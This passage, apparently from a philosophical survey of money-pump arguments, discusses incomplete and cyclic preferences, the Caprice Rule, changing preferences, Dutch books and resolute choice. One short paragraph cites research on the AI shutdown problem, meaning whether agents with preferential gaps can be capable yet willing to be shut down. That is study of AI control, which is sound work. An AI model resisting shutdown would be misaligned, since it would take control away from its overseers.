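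In the single-souring problem, A has utilities of 10 and 6, and A− has 9 and 5. A is higher on both, so the rule excludes the series that ends in A−. B has utilities of 6 and 10, so the rule excludes neither A nor B. In the four-offer pump, the rule excludes A− and A−− because A is better, and B− because B is better. The agent ends up with A or B and pays nothing.

The rule also prevents the agent from missing some gains. Suppose it can trade A for B, and then B for A+, the apple plus a cent. Wentworth earlier suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. Such an agent never pays in the single-souring problem, but here it refuses B and so can never get A+. The Caprice Rule rules out keeping A because A+ is available, so the agent accepts the first trade and ends up with B or A+.

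### Petersen's results

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves more general results about a similar rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent drops every available plan that it likes less than another, and then any plan that it regards as exactly as good as one it has dropped. It may follow any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier point.

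The results hold as long as the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it ranks each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefers at least one option to the next. This condition is weaker than full transitivity. Petersen distinguishes agents that no forcing pump can exploit from agents that also avoid non-forcing pumps and never pass up a sure gain.

| How the agent looks ahead | Rule | Result |
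|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | Strong maximality | No forcing pump works if there are no chance events |
| Naive choice | Dynamic Strong Maximality | The agent also avoids non-forcing pumps and missed gains |
| Backward induction | Strong maximality alone | The agent may still accept a loss or miss a gain |
| Backward induction | Dynamic Strong Maximality | The agent avoids both |

For naive choice, the result extends to trees with chance events if the probabilities of those events do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For backward induction, the result extends to such trees without this restriction.

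Petersen notes that ordinary backward induction is undefined when an agent faces a tie or a gap, so he uses a procedure from Rabinowicz. The agent solves the tree once for each option it might take at the node with the tie or gap, then compares the solutions. In the single-souring problem, if the agent assumes it would take A−, it should keep A. If it assumes it would take B, it may either keep A or move on to the choice between A− and B. It can then adopt any of the best plans it has found, provided it has no positive reason to depart from the plan later.

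Petersen's proofs for trees with chance events assume that the agent's preferences between plans stay the same from node to node. Both sides therefore hold preferences fixed, but they disagree about what an agent may do when those preferences do not settle the choice.

Petersen says that his results hold for trees of any size, including trees in which chance determines which offers arrive. He is responding to the practical worry that agents rarely know every future trade, and that small trees leave out opportunities that would matter in a larger world.

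Thornley and Petersen asked whether AI agents with preferential gaps could be both capable and willing to be shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that one recent design of this kind reduces performance, because its agents choose at random between shorter and longer runs even when the longer run would achieve more.

### Whether the rule breaks separability

A rule that restricts choices based on options already turned down violates separability if it is treated as a requirement of rationality. Suppose two agents with the same preferences each face a choice between A− and B. One had turned down A, and the other had never had A. The rule forbids only the first agent from taking A−, although both can still reach the same outcomes.

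This violation seems milder than the ones that would protect an agent with cyclic preferences from a money pump, since that agent would have to refuse a trade it prefers. The agent with a gap uses its history only to choose between options when it prefers neither. The usual objection to honoring sunk costs, that it leads people to choose options they like less, therefore does not apply here.

A defender could avoid the conflict by treating the rule as a habit that rationality neither requires nor forbids. Separability allows an agent to take either A− or B, so an agent that always happens to take B does nothing wrong. This may be enough for Thornley, who asks whether we must expect capable agents to complete their preferences. But it does not answer Gustafsson, who holds that moving on is irrational whatever the agent would then take. A defender who accepts separability must reject another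 of Gustafsson's premises. They could deny Rational Decomposition, for example, and say that the sequence ending in A− is irrational although neither choice in it is.

### Whether the gap survives the choice

Once the agent has given up A, the rule makes it choose B over A− every time. Someone watching might conclude that it prefers B. Critics of this approach worry that, over many choices, such an agent will come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

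Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent may choose at the start from what it actually chooses. He imagines a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off toward the water.

A single complete ranking would also lead to wrong predictions about such an agent. The agent may take either A+ or B when offered A, A+ and B, which a complete ranking could explain only as indifference between A+ and B. But an agent that was indifferent between them would have to take B+ when offered A+, B and B+, whereas an agent with a gap might still take A+.

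Petersen also considers agents who face offers they had never thought of. If the offers involve no new outcomes, following the rule never removes the agent's freedom to choose between options that were both acceptable at the start. New outcomes can remove some of this freedom, but only up to a limit set by the number of groups of options that the agent cannot compare with one another.

Whether the agent's preferences have stayed fixed again depends on whether preferences are judgements or dispositions to choose. The agent still judges neither A− nor B to be better, but it became disposed to choose B over A− only after giving up A. If preferences are dispositions, the agent therefore avoids the loss by acquiring a new preference partway through the tree, which constancy rules out.

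## When preferences may change or are not known in advance

An agent can reason backward even if it expects its preferences to change. At each node, it predicts its later choices using the preferences it expects to have then, and compares the results of its present options using the preferences it has now. Under the stability assumption, these preferences are the same. The renter who switched flats lost money because their ranking changed unexpectedly, but an agent can also pay because of a change it foresees.

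### A foreseen change of taste

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who plans how to spread spending over time but can revise the plan later. The weight this consumer gives a date depends on how far away it is, so the weights change as time passes.

Suppose an agent will choose at date 1 between $100 immediately and $150 at date 2. It values a dollar in the present at $1 and a dollar at any later date at $0.60.

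| When the agent judges | $100 at date 1 | $150 at date 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date 0 | 60 | 90 | Wait for the $150 |
| Date 1 | 100 | 90 | Take the $100 |

The agent's ranking is orderly at both dates, since each option has a numerical value, but it reverses between them. Working backward at date 0, the agent predicts that it will take the $100, which is worth $60 to it now. If the $100 option were removed, the agent would have to wait for the $150, which is worth $90 to it now. It will therefore pay up to $30 at date 0 to have the $100 option removed.

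The agent could have had the $150 for free by declining the offer and then waiting, so its payment resembles those in the Upfront and independence pumps. But the preference reversal explains this payment, and neither ranking need be flawed.

A naive agent wouldn't pay to bind itself, because it expects to wait anyway, but an exploiter can still take its money through two trades. Suppose the agent owns a claim to $100 at date 1. At date 0 the exploiter offers to replace this with a claim to $150 at date 2 for a fee of $25, and the agent accepts. At date 1 the exploiter offers $95 in cash for the new claim, and the agent accepts again because it now values that claim at $90. It has paid $25 to end up with $95 on the day it would have received $100. An agent that reasons backward foresees the second trade and refuses the first.

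Strotz proves that such a consumer is sure to confirm its original plan only if every extra period of delay multiplies the weight by the same number. If that number is 0.8, the two payments are worth 80 and 96 at date 0, and 100 and 120 at date 1, so the agent prefers to wait at both dates. In the example above, the first period of delay multiplies the weight by 0.6 and the second leaves it unchanged.

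Strotz describes two strategies for a consumer who foresees the conflict. One is precommitment, which means removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. He suggests this may explain why people join Christmas savings clubs with low returns, and he mentions that he took his own salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other, which he calls consistent planning, is to choose the best plan among those the consumer will actually follow. This is backward induction with changing preferences. A consumer who does not foresee the conflict keeps abandoning plans, and Strotz calls such a person a spendthrift.

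In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond extended the analysis beyond consumer spending. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, recounts Hammond's example of a person deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person's first choice is to take the drug for a while and stop before it does harm, their second is never to take it, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. Someone who reasons backward sees that they would not stop, which leaves only addiction or abstinence, so they abstain.

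In Strotz's case, preferences change because time passes, while in Hammond's, the agent's own choice changes them. Hammond treats the cases together because in both the preferences reverse, and an agent who foresaw the reversal might have chosen differently. Someone who abstains never acquires an addict's preferences, which is another reason for the assumption of constant preferences to cover nodes the agent never reaches.

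Changing preferences can even lead an agent to an outcome it always likes less than another available one. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who can watch an episode of a television series during a coffee break. Before the break, they would most like to watch one episode, then none, then two. After the first episode, they will want to watch a second more than they want to stop, but later they will return to their original ranking. If they reason backward, they predict that if they watch one episode, they will watch a second, so they watch none, even though they prefer one episode to none before, during and after the break.

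All three rankings place watching one episode above watching none. The paper denies that this makes watching one and stopping the best plan by the person's own standards. If the standard of success is the person's preferences, it changes when they do, and after the first episode the best plan by that standard is to watch two. An agent whose cyclic preferences stay fixed cannot appeal to such a change.

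### Changed preferences or a dislike of temptation?

An agent may pay for commitment even if its preferences will not change. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) compare two interpretations of a consumer who chooses an investment that locks money away. The usual interpretation is that the consumer wants to save now but will want to spend later. They propose instead that the consumer has the same preferences throughout, but resisting temptation takes effort.

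Applied to the choice between $100 and $150, this second reading gives the agent the following ranking at both dates:

- Best: receiving the $150 without having had the chance to take the $100.
- Next: taking the $100.
- Worst: receiving the $150 after resisting the $100.

An agent with this ranking takes the $100 if it is available and pays in advance to have it removed, just like an agent whose preferences reverse. But it is not paying for something it could have kept for free, because without paying, it could have had the $150 only along with the temptation to take the $100.

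The second reading describes outcomes more finely, which would be suspicious if done only to escape a money pump. Gustafsson would distinguish two outcomes only if rationality permits an agent not to be indifferent between them. The strain of resisting temptation seems to meet this condition, since it is unpleasant in itself. Caring about that strain is easier to defend than caring about the mere fact that one could once have kept A.

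### A foreseen change of belief

An agent's ranking of bets can change because its beliefs change, even if it values money the same way throughout. Rabinowicz uses such a case to question whether exploitability proves irrationality.

A principle called Reflection requires an agent's present beliefs to defer to its future ones. If an agent supposes that it will give a hypothesis H a probability of 1/2 tomorrow, then on that supposition it should give H a probability of 1/2 today. The principle seems too strong for an agent that has reason to distrust its future judgement. Suppose an agent fears that someone will brainwash it into doubting H. Let E be the event that its later probability for H is 1/2. The agent gives E a probability of 1/5, and its present probability for H given E is 3/4.

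A bookmaker offers three bets, all fair by the agent's probabilities at the time:

- Now, a bet that costs 1 and pays 5 if E happens.
- Now, a bet that costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a full refund if E does not happen.
- Later, and only if E happens, the agent may sell the bookmaker a bet on H for 10. The agent must then pay 20 if H is true.

| What happens | Bet on E | Bet on H | Sale of the later bet | Total |
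|---|---|---|---|---|
| E happens and H is true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| E happens and H is false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |
| E does not happen | −1 | Refunded | No offer | −1 |

The agent loses 1 whatever happens. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that anyone who violates Reflection, however good their reasons, is vulnerable to some set of bets like this.

Foresight does not protect the agent if the bookmaker will make the later offer in any case and adds a small reward for each bet the agent accepts. Working backward, the agent predicts that if E happens it will make the sale, because the sale will then look good. Refusing the first two bets would not prevent this and would forfeit two rewards. So the agent accepts everything, knowing that it will lose.

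The loss comes entirely from the sale. By the agent's present beliefs, the sale would bring in 10 and cost 15 on average, and it has a 1/5 chance of taking place, so the expected loss is 1. The first two bets are fair and only turn this expected loss into a certain one. Like Strotz's consumer, the agent would pay to bind itself, here up to 1.

Rabinowicz's argument in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* assumes even less. The agent need only believe that its present answers will affect neither the later offer nor how it responds to that offer. It doesn't have to predict that it will make the sale. The first two bets then leave it two rewards better off, whatever it does later.

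Rabinowicz considers the agent's beliefs well grounded because they take account of a real threat to its judgement. If well-grounded beliefs can expose an agent to a sure loss, the loss does not by itself show that the agent's attitudes are irrational. The same might be true of cyclic preferences.

### The exploited couple

Rabinowicz's other comparison is with a married couple who share their possessions but can each trade them without the other's consent. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. An exploiter lets the wife trade A for C, then the husband trade C for B, and then the wife trade B for A−. The couple end up with what they started with, less a payment, although neither has cyclic preferences.

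A wife who looked ahead could stop this series by refusing the first trade, if the exploiter then went away. But the Upfront design works against the couple even if both of them know everything:

| Offer | Who decides | Accepting leads to | Declining leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: C for A | Wife | C | A | Accept |
| 2: B for A | Husband | B | C | Accept |
| 1: A− for A | Wife | A− | B | Accept |

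The wife pays to stop her husband from making a trade she would dislike. Nobody would call her irrational for this, or him for preferring B to C. Differences in belief can have the same effect. If the wife distrusts her husband's judgement about H, the bookmaker can sell her the first two bets and buy the last one from him.

Strotz had already compared a consumer over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate. Rabinowicz uses the couple much as Hedden uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. A couple may do well to coordinate, but practical rationality does not require either partner to do so, and Rabinowicz thinks the same is true of a person at different times.

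### What the comparisons leave standing

Rabinowicz grants that a defender of the money pump can resist the comparison with Reflection. An agent who violates Reflection expects its judgement to get worse, whereas the agent with cyclic preferences expects to keep exactly the preferences it has now.

The victim of brainwashing will have distorted beliefs when making the sale, so we can blame the loss on those beliefs. The couple's case is harder to dismiss because both partners are rational throughout. But they disagree about B and C, so Gustafsson's reply to the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma applies here too.

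Levi argues that losing money to a money pump does not show that an agent is irrational, even when its preferences are stable. Rabinowicz reports that Levi describes the pump as a tax on people with cyclic preferences. An agent is irrational if it picks one option when another available option would be better whatever happened, but Levi holds that an agent at the first offer does not have the option of refusing every offer. He accepts the argument against someone who takes a losing set of bets all at once, because that person could have refused the whole set.

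Rabinowicz replies that the two cases can be made alike. Suppose the agent could settle its answers to all the offers at the start, but considers each offer separately when it arrives. Like someone who judges a set of simultaneous bets one by one, it could refuse them all but never considers doing so. Rabinowicz concludes that both kinds of argument support only the conditional claim that people who want to make their decisions one at a time had better satisfy these constraints. He thinks transitivity, unlike Reflection, has a strong claim to be a real requirement of rationality, but that its defenders must establish this in some other way.

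### When the agent is unsure what it will prefer

The agents discussed so far have foreseen their later attitudes, or at least known what would follow from them, but people are often less sure. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin note that well-being depends on past behaviour, temporary fluctuations in taste and changes in one's surroundings, so a person whose tastes may change has to predict those changes.

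Strotz thought that such uncertainty explains why people do not bind themselves more often, since it also makes them willing to pay to keep options open. Suppose that in the choice between $100 and $150, an unexpected bill at date 1 would triple the value of the $100 to the agent, so that taking it would be worth 180 at date 0 instead of 60. If the probability of the bill is e, staying free is worth 60 + 120e, while binding itself to wait is worth 90. The agent therefore prefers to bind itself only if e is less than 1/4, and would pay to keep the choice if e is greater.

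Uncertainty could stop a money pump in a similar way. In the Upfront pump, the agent pays because it predicts that it would take C at the last offer. Suppose it thinks there is a probability q that by then it will have come to prefer A to C, and so would keep A. Refusing B at the second offer is then a gamble that yields A with probability q and C with probability 1 − q.

An agent with cyclic preferences has no utility function with which to evaluate this gamble. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a measure that the agent can use instead. It assigns each pair of options a number φ(X, Y), the strength of the preference for X over Y. The measure is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). To compare an option with a gamble, the agent takes the strength of its preference for the option over each of the gamble's possible results and averages these strengths, weighted by the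 results' probabilities.

Suppose the preferences around the cycle are equally strong, so that φ(A, B) = φ(B, C) = φ(C, A) = 1. At the second offer, the strength of the preference for B over refusing is

q · φ(B, A) + (1 − q) · φ(B, C) = −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q.

If q is below 1/2, this is positive and the agent would accept B. At the first offer it therefore chooses between A− and B, and it pays. If q is above 1/2, it would refuse B. Refusing to pay at the first offer then leads to A or C, both of which it prefers to A−, so it does not pay.

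If the taste flipped, the agent would rank A above B and B above C, and its preferences would no longer be cyclic. So an agent that sees a chance of just under 1/2 of being free of the cycle by the last offer will still pay. The amount it would pay does not fall as q rises towards 1/2, because it is certain to take B as long as q is below 1/2.

The threshold in this illustration depends on its assumptions. If the preference for A over B were three times as strong as the preference for B over C, the threshold would be 1/4. The agent must also be sure that its other preferences will last, and it must judge the gamble by its present preferences. Whether an agent should rely on its present preferences when they may change is disputed. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* surveys the debate, including work on experiences that transform what a person cares about.

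Some threshold exists under much weaker assumptions. When q is close to 0, refusing B is nearly the same as getting C, which the agent likes less than B. When q is close to 1, refusing B is nearly the same as keeping A, which the agent likes more than B. Unless tiny changes in probability can reverse its preferences at these extremes, a large enough doubt will protect the agent from the money pump, but a small one will not.

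Doubt about the second offer instead weakens the agent's reason to pay. Suppose the agent is sure that it would take C at the last offer, but thinks there is a probability r that it will prefer C to B when B is on offer. If it declines to pay, it ends up with B with probability 1 − r and with C with probability r. Ignoring the small payment, the strength of its preference for paying is (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r. The threshold is again 1/2, but the exploiter has to ask for less as r rises.

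The agent might also be unsure of its current preferences. Suppose the drinker has never tried coffee with three lumps, and thinks there is a 70% chance of liking it better than coffee with one. The calculation above uses only their preferences between A and B and between B and C, so it applies unchanged with q = 0.3, and they pay. If they would in fact like one lump better, then their ranking was orderly and stable all along, and they paid because they did not know what it was.

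### Seeing only part of the way ahead

Even an agent with stable preferences may be unable to predict its choices far ahead. *Boundedly rational backward induction* (Ke 2019) models an agent that reasons backward perfectly for a fixed number of stages. Beyond that, the agent assigns each part of the tree some kind of average of the values in that part, instead of the highest value.

In Ke's example, an agent can take 1.8, or move on to a choice between 2 and a further node that offers 0, 1.5 or 3. A third branch is worth at most 1. An agent with full foresight would move on to get the 3. Ke's agent cannot yet see clearly what it would do at the further node, so it values that node at the average, 1.5, and moves on expecting to take the 2. After that move, the further node is within its range of foresight, so it sees that it can get the 3 and changes its plan.

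The agent's ranking of the final results stays the same, though its choices might look like a change of taste to an observer. Ke suggests that such an agent may know the whole tree but be unable to predict or trust its own later choices, so it treats them all as equally likely. The average can also be cautious, giving extra weight to the bad results.

Ke's model assumes a complete and transitive ranking, so it does not cover the coffee drinker. But we can see what limited foresight would do in the two pumps by supposing that the drinker considers only the current offer and the next one.

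In the standard pump, a drinker with partial foresight expects that if they accept C, they will trade it for B and keep B. They prefer A to B, so they refuse and keep A. In the Upfront pump, they expect to refuse B at the second offer and keep A, so they don't pay. Once they reach the second offer, they foresee the third and take B to avoid ending up with C. They like B less than A, but they have paid nothing. Partial foresight therefore protects the drinker from paying in both pumps, although myopia costs them money in one and full foresight does in the other.

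### Telling naive and sophisticated agents apart

Since naive and sophisticated agents fall for different offers, it would be useful to tell them apart by their choices. Gul and Pesendorfer propose asking agents to choose in advance between sets of options. The table below gives the value at date 0 of each set an agent might face at date 1 in the choice between $100 and $150.

| Options at date 1 | Value to a naive agent | Value to a sophisticated agent |
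|---|---|---|
| Only $100 now | 60 | 60 |
| Only $150 later | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 90 | 60 |

Both agents will take the $100 if they have the choice. A sophisticated agent knows this, so it will pay nothing to keep the $150 as an option. A naive agent will pay up to $30 for that option and then not use it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's test, an agent's predictions are correct if removing options it will not choose does not change its earlier decisions. The test does not require asking the agent what it expects.

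Ordinary spending is less revealing. Suppose a consumer has $220 to spend over three periods, earns no interest, and gets utility ln c from spending c dollars in a period. As before, the consumer gives the present full weight and every later period a weight of 0.6. At the start, it most prefers to spend $100, then $60, then $60. But in the second period it will prefer to spend $75 of the remaining $120 and leave $45 for the third.

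A naive consumer spends $100 in the first period and is then surprised by its own behaviour. A sophisticated consumer foresees that it will split its savings unevenly, but it also spends $100 at first. With logarithmic utility, the uneven split lowers the value of its savings by the same amount however much it saves, so it has no reason to save more or less. Both consumers spend $100, $75 and $45 over the three periods. A consumer whose tastes never changed and who gave the periods fixed weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.45 would spend the same amounts.

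Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, identify wider classes of preferences for which naive and sophisticated consumers make the same purchases at all prices, and for which some fixed utility function would explain those purchases. They show that no series of market trades can impoverish such a consumer. So a change of taste does not always make an agent exploitable, even if the agent fails to foresee it. The two consumers in the example would still differ, because only the sophisticated one would pay to commit to spending $60 in each later period.

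With other utility functions, foresight can raise or lower saving. *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) studies a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which equals 1 in the logarithmic case. It shows that the sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one in every period if and only if θ is at least 1. The result fails in versions of the model where spending is not proportional to wealth.

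Researchers face a further difficulty because abandoned plans leave no record. In *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023) ask what can be learned from actual choices alone. They examine an earlier test for sophisticated consumers who, like the one above, give extra weight to the present. The test checks whether spending satisfies the equations that hold when such a consumer's choices are optimal. They show that some spending patterns pass even though no such consumer would choose them. With three periods, every spending pattern passes if prices fall from the first period to the second and then fall by a smaller proportion from the second to the third.

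They then give exact tests for naive and sophisticated agents, for use when a researcher sees the same agent choose from many sets of options. Each test checks for cycles in the preferences that the choices would reveal if the agent were of that type. Because the tests need repeated choices by the same person, they suit laboratory experiments better than household surveys, which may record each consumer only once.

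## Sticking to a plan instead of reasoning backward

Naive and sophisticated agents decide afresh at every choice node. A resolute agent instead picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even where it would have chosen differently without the plan. Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in the 1980s. A resolute agent looks ahead, but it doesn't treat its later choices as limits on which plans it can adopt.

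Suppose the coffee drinker is resolute and faces the Upfront pump. They hold A, and the exploiter will offer A−, then B, then C in exchange. They plan to decline all three offers, follow that plan, and keep A for free.

Two other plans also avoid the payment. Each of the three requires the drinker to hold firm exactly once, assuming they carry out the rest of the plan.

| Plan | Offer at which the drinker must hold firm | What they prefer there |
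|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 3 | C to A |
| End up with C | 2 | B to C |
| End up with B | 1 | A− to B |

Backward induction excludes all three plans because it assumes that the drinker never holds firm in this way.

Rabinowicz points out that resoluteness helps only if the cycle is benign, meaning that some outcome is worth choosing from the whole set. If the cycle is vicious, no plan is justified, so the agent has none to stick to. McClennen avoids this case by requiring that any reasonable way of evaluating options leave at least one acceptable. Howard Sobel doubted that even a benign cycle is safe, because as an agent becomes sure that it will choose one option, its beliefs change, and another option may start to look better.

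### What a resolute agent gives up

In the Upfront pump, the drinker predicts taking C at the third offer because they expect to still prefer C to A and separability makes their earlier plan irrelevant. A resolute drinker must therefore reject one of these two assumptions or change the decision tree. Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and argues that none answers the money-pump argument.

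| Version | At the third offer, after planning to keep A | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | The drinker prefers C but keeps A | Separability |
| Revision | The drinker has come to prefer A | Constant preferences |
| Constraint | The drinker can no longer take C | Neither, but the tree is different |
| Second-order | The drinker prefers C, but a preference for being steadfast prevails | Separability, unless steadfastness counts among their ordinary preferences |
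| Conservative | The drinker takes C, because they prefer it | Separability, if rationality requires following the plan in other cases |
| Fine-grained | The drinker prefers keeping A as planned to taking C and breaking the plan | Separability if outcomes are just cups of coffee, neither if they include plan-keeping |

### Acting against a preference

In the counter-preferential version, the drinker prefers C, all things considered, but declines it anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational. The descriptions of the outcomes already include everything the drinker cares about, so the drinker has no further reason to choose A.

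The philosopher David Gauthier suggested that the drinker has a reason to follow the plan because it leaves them better off. Without it, they would have paid and ended up with A−. Gustafsson replies, as the philosopher Michael Bratman did, that this is a reason to adopt the plan but not to complete it. By the third offer, the drinker has already avoided paying, and the alternative to A is now C, which they prefer.

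The two sides use different standards of success, which Thoma distinguished in 2020. By the first, an agent does well if it brings about, at each moment, the prospect it then most prefers among those still open. By the second, it does well if it satisfies its preferences over the prospects that were open at the start. The first standard supports backward induction, and the second supports choosing whatever one would have picked from a list of all the plans. Thoma argues that a money-pump argument cannot rely on both, because neither standard supports both ways of choosing, and the two standards conflict for an agent who violates independence. Gustafsson answers that they never conflict for an expected-utility maximizer, and that if other agents must violate one of them, this is the conclusion the argument was meant to establish. This answer will persuade only someone who accepts both standards.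 A defender of resolute choice can accept the second alone, and by that standard the drinker has no reason to regret declining C.

### Changing the preference

In his 1990 book, McClennen explained resoluteness mainly by revision. As Rabinowicz describes it, adopting a plan leads the agent to revise its judgement of what is worth choosing later, so it no longer feels tempted to deviate.

This version faces the same objection as any revision: if the drinker must give up the cycle to be safe, the argument against the cycle has succeeded. Gustafsson adds that the drinker can now decline the first offer either with or without adopting the plan and changing their preferences. He thinks the tree should show these as separate options. If changing preferences costs more than the exploiter charges, the drinker would rather pay the exploiter.

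Rabinowicz rejects the extra branch. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot" but makes a new decision at every node, where it could still deviate, so choosing a plan is not a separate move at the start. This seems right for an agent who must keep resisting C. It is less convincing for an agent who has lost the desire for C, because in that case adopting the plan had an effect that declining the first offer would not have had.

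The drinker already has a strict preference at every step of the cycle, which counts against the defense that the agent only fills in preferences it had not yet formed.

### Losing the ability to deviate

On the constraint version, adopting the plan makes the drinker unable to accept B or C. Gustafsson objects that planning does not normally have this effect, since people who stick to a plan could still have departed from it. If the drinker does have a way to make themselves unable to accept B or C, it belongs in the decision tree as an extra option, just as Odysseus could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or free. We could again attach a cost to that option.

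Rabinowicz takes self-control more seriously. People can influence their later choices to some degree, usually more over short periods than long ones, and they can get better at it with practice. He considers self-control desirable but not rationally required, because whether a choice is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values at the time. Self-control may protect many real people from exploiters. But given Preferential Invulnerability, Gustafsson's argument needs only one possible agent who has cyclic preferences and lacks self-control.

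### A preference for being steadfast

McClennen suggested in 1997 that an agent might keep its ordinary preferences but also have a second-order preference for steadfastness that moves it to follow the plan. Gustafsson replies that expected utility theory concerns overall preferences, which should already include any desire for steadfastness strong enough to determine the choice. Someone might still want to distinguish what tempts them from what they want to guide them. But once we count everything that guides the drinker, they prefer keeping A as planned to taking C, which is the fine-grained version.

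McClennen thought the best account would probably combine revised preferences, lost options and second-order preferences. But he admitted, in a passage Rabinowicz quotes, that he had not yet found a combination that fully satisfied him.

### Deviating only when one prefers to

The conservative version, which Rabinowicz proposed in 1995, is less demanding. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This doesn't protect the coffee drinker, who prefers C at the third offer, but it would protect an agent with preferential gaps, much as the Caprice Rule does.

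In Gustafsson's four-offer money pump against gaps in preference, the agent holds an apple, A, and might plan to keep it. At the last offer, it can swap A for B−, a slightly soured orange, and it has no preference between the two. If it must stick to its plan, it keeps A, so it has no reason to pay at the start.

Gustafsson doesn't think it is irrational to take B− at that point. The agent ruled out a plan ending in B− only because it could have had B, the unsoured orange, and B is no longer available. The best reply is to treat the conservative rule as a prediction of what the agent will do. Rabinowicz stressed that agents may reasonably expect themselves to follow their plans when they have no preference against doing so. An agent that habitually follows its plans in such cases can predict that it will keep A, even if taking B− would have been equally rational.

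### Caring about the plan

On the fine-grained version, outcomes include whether the agent kept to its plan. So at the third offer, the drinker chooses between A with the plan kept and C with the plan broken, and may prefer the first.

Gustafsson objects that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to carry it out. The considerations that favoured the plan no longer apply at the third offer. Leaving the plan aside, the drinker preferred C to A even when they adopted it. So he considers it irrational to care about the plan for its own sake. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality, which would not limit what an agent may care about.

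A defender could accept some limits but reject this one. Many people value keeping their resolutions, and someone who often breaks them may stop believing the next one. That loss of confidence would be a harm, so everyone should count it as part of the outcome. But we can imagine a drinker who would lose no confidence, and the defender must then say that keeping the plan still matters.

A resolute agent may also have to care about how it reaches an outcome. Rabinowicz illustrates this with the repeated-offers pump. Suppose the drinker plans to trade A for C, then C for B, and then stop. After the first trade, they could decline B and accept it when the exploiter offers it again. They would end up with B either way, so they have a reason to take B on schedule only if they care about following the plan itself.

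Some online critics of money pumps extend the fine-grained idea to whole histories. A contributor to *a confusion about preference orderings*, a LessWrong forum discussion, describes an agent that goes round from A to B to C forever and pays each time. The agent may like that history, and its preferences among histories may contain no cycle. The blog essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who pays a dollar for each trip between two cities because they value the journey as well as the destination. These examples show that an observer can mistake orderly preferences for cyclic ones. They don't help the coffee drinker, who cares only about sugar and taste.

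### The mother and the coin

Mark Machina used an example adapted from the economist Peter Diamond to defend the idea that the rest of the tree can matter. A mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either. The coin lands heads, which means Abigail gets the treat. The mother now prefers giving it to Abigail.

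If we describe the outcomes only by who gets the treat, no utility function fits her preferences, because a toss between two equally good outcomes would have the same expected utility as each of them. Her behaviour also conflicts with separability, which requires her to choose as if only the remaining options mattered. After the toss, she can still give the treat to either child or toss again, as she could before. If only those options mattered, she should toss again, and then again, but she sensibly stops because she has already tossed.

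Gustafsson replies that the description of the outcomes leaves out something the mother cares about. If she didn't care about fairness, she would have had no reason to toss the coin. Abigail getting the treat after winning a fair toss is a different outcome from Benjamin getting it after losing one. Once we describe the outcomes this way, the mother's preference fits both separability and expected utility theory.

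The reply explains the mother's choice well, but it is harder to apply to the agent who violates independence. That agent runs a 75% risk of getting nothing, survives it, and then, on Machina's view, should gamble as planned instead of taking $3,000. To treat this case like the mother's, we would have to say that $3,000 after surviving a risk is a different outcome from $3,000 without one. But Benjamin could complain if his mother ignored the toss, while nobody could complain if the agent ignored a risk that is now over. The mother's case therefore shows that the past can affect what an outcome is like, which separability allows, but not that a plan should matter when the outcomes are otherwise the same.

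### Choosing a whole policy at the start

*On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects separability altogether by appealing to updatelessness, an idea from online discussions of decision theory. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which branch of the tree it was on. In the essay's words, "You are not just choosing/caring for yourself", but also for your counterparts on other branches.

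Sticking to a plan is most attractive when what happens on one branch depends on what the agent would do on another. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 · 10,000 − 0.5 · 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin lands tails, you can no longer reach the heads branch, so separability implies that you should refuse. A predictor who foresees this will give you nothing on heads.

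The Upfront pump has a similar structure, except that the drinker is their own predictor. They pay at the first offer because they predict taking C at the third. If they were the sort of agent who would keep A, they would foresee that and pay nothing. Gustafsson replied to Gauthier that the danger of paying is already past by the third offer. This will not persuade someone who would pay the $100 on tails, when the chance of the $10,000 is also past.

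A defender of money pumps could restrict separability to trees in which no prize depends on a prediction of the agent's behaviour. The Upfront pump would still qualify, since the exploiter makes the same offers whatever anyone predicts. The case for updatelessness would then have to extend to trees where the agent's policy affects only its own choices. The essay's author still believes that rational preferences are transitive, and so rejects Gustafsson's argument but not its conclusion about cycles.

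### Planning only what one will carry out

Rabinowicz proposed wise choice, a compromise between resolute choice and backward induction. The agent considers whether it would carry out each plan if it adopted that plan. It discards the plans it would abandon and picks one with an acceptable outcome from the rest.

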